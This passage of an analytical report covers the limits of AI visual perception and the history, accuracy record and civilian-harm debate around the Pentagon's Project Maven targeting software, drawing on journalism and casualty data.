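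This suggests that perception limits the models more than reasoning does. However, the experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because a perfect description also leaves less reasoning to do. For example, if the text gives the positions of a sofa and a door, a model needs only arithmetic to find the distance between them.

Models also struggle with motion. *Beyond Static Vision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models by showing them five frames of a moving liquid and asking which of four pictures came next. GPT-4o scored at most 39.8%, compared with 25% for guessing, and one family of models did slightly worse as it grew from 2 billion to 26 billion parameters. These models were already old by 2026, and letting them reason before answering helped. On a related task, detecting whether a sequence contained an inserted frame that did not belong, reasoning raised one model's score from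 54% to 79%.

*Youtu-VL* suggests why models might represent space poorly. Most are trained only to predict text, so training does not penalize them for losing visual details that the text does not mention. Tencent's researchers trained their model to predict pieces of the image as well.

Robotics research supports the idea that what a model has to predict matters more than its size. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters from the company DeepCybo. The company built the model's first round of physical training from about 30,000 hours of video of people doing everyday tasks. Besides answering questions, the model learned to predict hand movements and what the scene would look like afterwards, including a depth map. Across 28 tests of the understanding a robot needs, it averaged 72.5%, compared with 73.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 73.0% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. DeepCybo chose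 the tests, so the near tie deserves some caution.

Given a camera view and an instruction, the same model also plans the next 16 steps of a robot arm's path. This tests perception more strictly than answering questions does, because an arm that misjudges a distance will miss the object. DeepCybo illustrates this ability with examples, while its headline scores measure understanding.

The two explanations overlap. More data does seem to help when it contains depth, movement and consequences, and a model would need the same kind of data to form a better representation of space. The evidence gives much less support to the idea that training a larger model in the same way will be enough.

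### What companies paid for

The commission's premise that private companies might not invest in this research was wrong for photographs and video, since OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Tencent and others all funded models that interpret them. The premise is harder to judge for other kinds of data.

Companies do not usually publish their research spending by type of sensor, so the best guide is which inputs their products accept. Google DeepMind (2026) lists text, images, video and audio as inputs for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that interprets physical surroundings for robots. It does not list radar or infrared. Warehouse robots can generally do without those sensors, but a drone needs them to find vehicles at night or through smoke.

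Private companies also worked with radar. Waymo sells rides in driverless taxis that combine cameras, lidar and radar, and investors have put billions of dollars into the company. Google built AlphaEarth Foundations, an Earth-observation model that uses both radar and optical images. Much of its data came free from satellites that European and American taxpayers had paid for. Private money thus went into combining sensors where there was a civilian market or a public archive, and neither offers many examples of camouflaged vehicles in thermal video or of military radar signatures.

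The case for public spending is clearest when the data is classified, because a company cannot train a model on images it is not allowed to hold. An agency that wants a general model to recognize a foreign missile launcher in infrared has to supply the images, secure computers and labelers with security clearances, and it will usually have to pay for the training too.

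## Military use and its measured results, 2017 to 2026

The US military wanted automated perception mainly because it was recording far more video than its people could watch. In 2017 battlefield footage "overwhelmed" thousands of analysts, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017). Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson wrote a detailed history of the Pentagon's response, *Project Maven* (2026). In *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026), an interview about the book, she said that the military sometimes analyzed as little as 4% of what it collected.

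More analysts would not have solved the whole problem, because targets hide and move, and the time to decide can be very short. Just before one planned drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice that a shepherd had walked into view. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that when the Pentagon's team later ran the same video through its software, the software detected him in less than a second. This is only one case, and probably one the team liked to tell, but it shows the faster detection the military hoped to get.

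In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to combine live video, satellite images, radar, map data and classified intelligence reports into a constantly updated picture of missile and space threats. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the software must produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. A long-range missile can travel at about 7 kilometers a second, so it can cover 35 kilometers in five seconds and 14 in two.

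The request resembles the commission's 2020 sentence but adds numbers for delay and data volume. On accuracy, the office asked only for "significant" improvements over existing systems. It also said that current tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart and to track emerging threats, so at least one part of the Pentagon considered the problem unsolved.

### From drone video to the war with Iran

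Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense and later the commission's vice chairman, approved Project Maven in April 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that he was impressed by a demonstration of a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. A startup had trained the model on unclassified drone videos for $120,000.

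The military began using the software in war in December 2017, on video from small ScanEagle drones. It was the older kind of system, a chain of separate programs. One program drew boxes around people, vehicles and buildings and tracked them, and another, called Minotaur, calculated their map coordinates, a task analysts had previously done by hand. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) places these trials at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. Manson found that special operators in Somalia also received the software that month, thought it useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some use out of it. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

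By the end of 2018 more than 60 sites had used Maven. Google, which supplied some of the algorithms, decided not to renew its contract after employees protested. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company, for the software that became the Maven Smart System.

In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, began testing that software for targeting in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. That summer a program scanned satellite images of a base in North Carolina and picked out a decommissioned tank. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and a rocket launcher destroyed the tank. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven*, which reproduces the opening of a 2024 Bloomberg report, reports that US troops had never before hit a target that AI software had found and recognized for them. CSET's *Building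 the Tech Coalition* describes how the exercises progressed from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. The corps had previously involved people in six steps between collecting data and reporting the result of a strike. With Maven it involved them in only two, deciding to act and carrying out the action.

Ukraine was Maven's first large test against a modern army. The corps already had people in Germany when Russia invaded in February 2022, and they soon began using Maven to look for Russian forces in satellite images. The algorithms had been trained on images of deserts and could not recognize tanks in snow. The team collected new images of the Russian columns and pressed its contractors to retrain the models overnight. It kept about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms. By May the corps was frequently sending Ukraine the approximate locations of possible targets, which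 it called "points of interest" so that the United States would not appear to be fighting Russia directly. It sent 267 of them on the busiest day.

By 2024, US forces were using Maven to find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. The largest known use was in the 2026 war with Iran, when US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

### What the Maven Smart System does

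The Maven Smart System shows data from many sources on one digital map. Manson put the number of feeds at about 179 in March 2026. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's 2024 report, describes yellow outlines around potential targets and blue ones around friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other places that troops must not strike. The software also suggests which weapon to use on which target and passes the request up the chain of command for approval.

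In an interview with Manson, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, distinguished gathering the feeds into a single view from interpreting them, two functions that people tend to confuse (Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*). Only interpreting them is scene understanding. In the example of the trucks at the bridge, a map could show the radar track, the thermal video and the radio message about the closed bridge in the right place, but a person would still have to work out that the column is stuck.

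Gathering feeds in one place is valuable by itself. In 2011, years before Project Maven, a Palantir data platform that used no computer vision gained 250 users in Afghanistan within eight weeks. Its combined records showed that US forces had raided one location at least 20 times. The popularity of the Maven Smart System is therefore weak evidence that its computer vision works well.

The interpreting half, as Manson and others describe it, consists mostly of object detection, plus alerts when equipment moves or builds up. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 labeled images. These methods are much closer to the purpose-built systems of 2020 than to the general models companies have developed since.

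Language models were added to the system later. Manson has reported that the military uses Anthropic's model Claude within the Maven Smart System. She told Bateman that the language models were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding targets through computer vision. An official told her that the technology had raised capacity from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that language models raised it to as many as 5,000.

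The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery for the US government, had promised that by June 2026 it would have intelligence products made entirely by machine. Manson said in her 2026 interview about the book that the agency was producing reports "that no human eyes or hands have touched". She did not say when the first one went out, so it is unclear whether the agency met its deadline. More importantly, she gave no error rate.

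### The accuracy record

Officials and journalists have given several figures for how well Maven's algorithms perform. The figures measure different things, and most come from one book.

| Setting | Reported result | What it measures | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone video, December 2017 | 60%, then about 80% | Objects identified correctly | Account of the first trials in Government Executive |
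| Somalia, early use | More than half wrong | Share of detections that were incorrect | Manson's book |
| First models in new terrain | Below 30%, at times below 10% | "Detection accuracy", not defined | Manson's book |
| Afghanistan and the Philippines | 70% and 30% | "Success rate", not defined | Manson's book |
| Tests reported in 2024 | Software about 60%, soldiers 84% | Objects identified correctly | Bloomberg |
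| Ukraine, well after 2022 | Ten per square kilometer | Incorrect detections by area | Manson's book |

The 80% figure is the most favorable, and it applies to software that the team had just tuned to one location, updating the algorithm six times in about eight days. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the location differed from the training videos, with more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. The figure also excludes objects the software missed, so it may be closer to precision than to recall.

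Manson found that more than half of early detections were wrong, which means precision was below 50%. This does not necessarily contradict the 80% figure, since the places and versions may have differed. Algorithms labeled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia, and labeled trees as people and rocks as buildings in Afghanistan.

The drop from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines is a clear case of distribution shift. The models had learned to pick out people against dusty yellow ground, but in the Philippines people walked in front of thick green jungle. Bloomberg's 2024 comparison supports this explanation, because the software's success rate was lower outside deserts. It is also the only comparison in the table with a human score, and the software's score of 60% is much less informative without one. Soldiers were wrong or unsure about one object in six, while the software failed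 on two in five.

The figure from Ukraine is harder to interpret because it is a false-alarm rate per square kilometer, and precision also depends on how many real targets are in the area searched. Suppose the software finds eight of the ten trucks near the bridge, all within one square kilometer. If it also makes ten false detections there, 8 of its 18 detections are correct, or 44%. If those ten trucks are the only vehicles in a search of 100 square kilometers, the same false-alarm rate produces 1,000 false detections alongside the eight correct ones, and precision falls below 1%. The software could be quite useful to an analyst who already knows roughly where to look, but nearly useless for searching a whole province.

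These numbers are not enough to establish a trend over time. None comes with a published test set or sample size, and Kraus notes that the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. The anecdotes suggest that the algorithms improved, especially after retraining on local images, but nobody outside the program can say by how much.

### Opponents who hide and deceive

The tank in the 2020 exercise stood on a training range and had no crew trying to hide it. A real opponent will try to hide its tanks, and can look for whatever reduces accuracy most and keep doing it. This is a reason to distrust accuracy figures from tests, separate from the accidental effects of snow and jungle.

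Camouflage lowers recall by making real vehicles look like their surroundings, while decoys lower precision because the software mistakes them for vehicles. If an army sets out three decoys for every real launcher and the software cannot distinguish them with any of its sensors, three quarters of its launcher detections will be wrong, however well it scored in testing. Errors can also occur without deliberate deception, as in Ukraine, where the algorithms performed poorly on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

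The remedy is to collect new images and retrain, which requires someone to have saved the data. When the Maven team tried to build an algorithm to find submarines, it discovered that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. A defense official told Manson that the United States now watches China's military "all the time" to get training data. That data should help with ships and vehicles in ordinary use, but it will help less with disguises that China saves for a war.

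### The case that officials make

Pentagon officials mostly point to how many people use the Maven Smart System and how fast it works. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. In March the deputy secretary of defense ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance says that passing on targeting data took 12 hours in 2020 and now takes under a minute.

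These are achievements if the targets were the right ones, but the figures cannot show whether they were. They also do not show how many of the 13,000 targets the software found and how many were already on a list before the war.

One target on the first day was a girls' school. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base, but by 2026 it was listed online as a school, and its playgrounds were visible in satellite images. Kevin Baker, a historian of technology, blamed the deaths on people who had failed to update a database and on a system fast enough to make that failure lethal. A detector built to find tanks and launchers would not report a playground. Software of the kind the commission described might have detected that the images no longer matched the building's label in the database, if someone had run it on recent images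 before the strike.

During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told the broadcaster NPR that he and his two friends were farm workers driving home. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. Maven correctly detected the vehicle, but judging whether the men in it were a threat required an understanding of the scene that object detection does not provide.

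### Civilian deaths in Somalia

In November 2026 the journalist Namir Shabibi compared alleged US strikes in Somalia during the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with those in the two years after. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which The Intercept co-published, used records from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties. The table gives the counts reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), with deaths per strike calculated from them.

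| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 occurred because strikes killed more civilians on average.

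Maven might have contributed to both, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Shabibi acknowledges these changes.

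The timing of the strikes suggests that policy mattered a good deal. The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About*, also using Airwars data, gives 19 strikes for 2016. If both counts use the same definition, roughly 45 of the 64 earlier strikes took place in 2017, so the pace had already more than doubled before Maven arrived. The operators had also disconnected the software for part of the later period.

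The change in how often strikes harmed civilians is also uncertain. The reported rates imply that about 9 of 64 strikes harmed civilians, compared with at least 31 of 153. A gap this large would appear by chance roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

A much better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules. If the Pentagon has the data needed for this comparison, it keeps them secret. After a February 2024 strike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had used AI, Airwars (2026) reported. A senior official had earlier said that those strikes used AI targeting.

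The Somalia comparison therefore cannot show that Maven caused more civilian deaths or that it prevented any. Shabibi's more careful claim in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* is that there is no evidence for the benefit that advocates promised.

The Intercept's article includes no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology was critical to deterring wars and to protecting civilians during them, but gave no figures. Some people who worked on Maven argue more specifically that it could have prevented civilian deaths. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul that did not use Maven killed ten civilians, and one team member wrote that they would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. The video of the shepherd suggests that this is possible. To test the claim, the Pentagon would have to run the software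 on recordings of past strikes, including ones that went well, and publish how often it correctly warned of civilians and how often it raised a false alarm.
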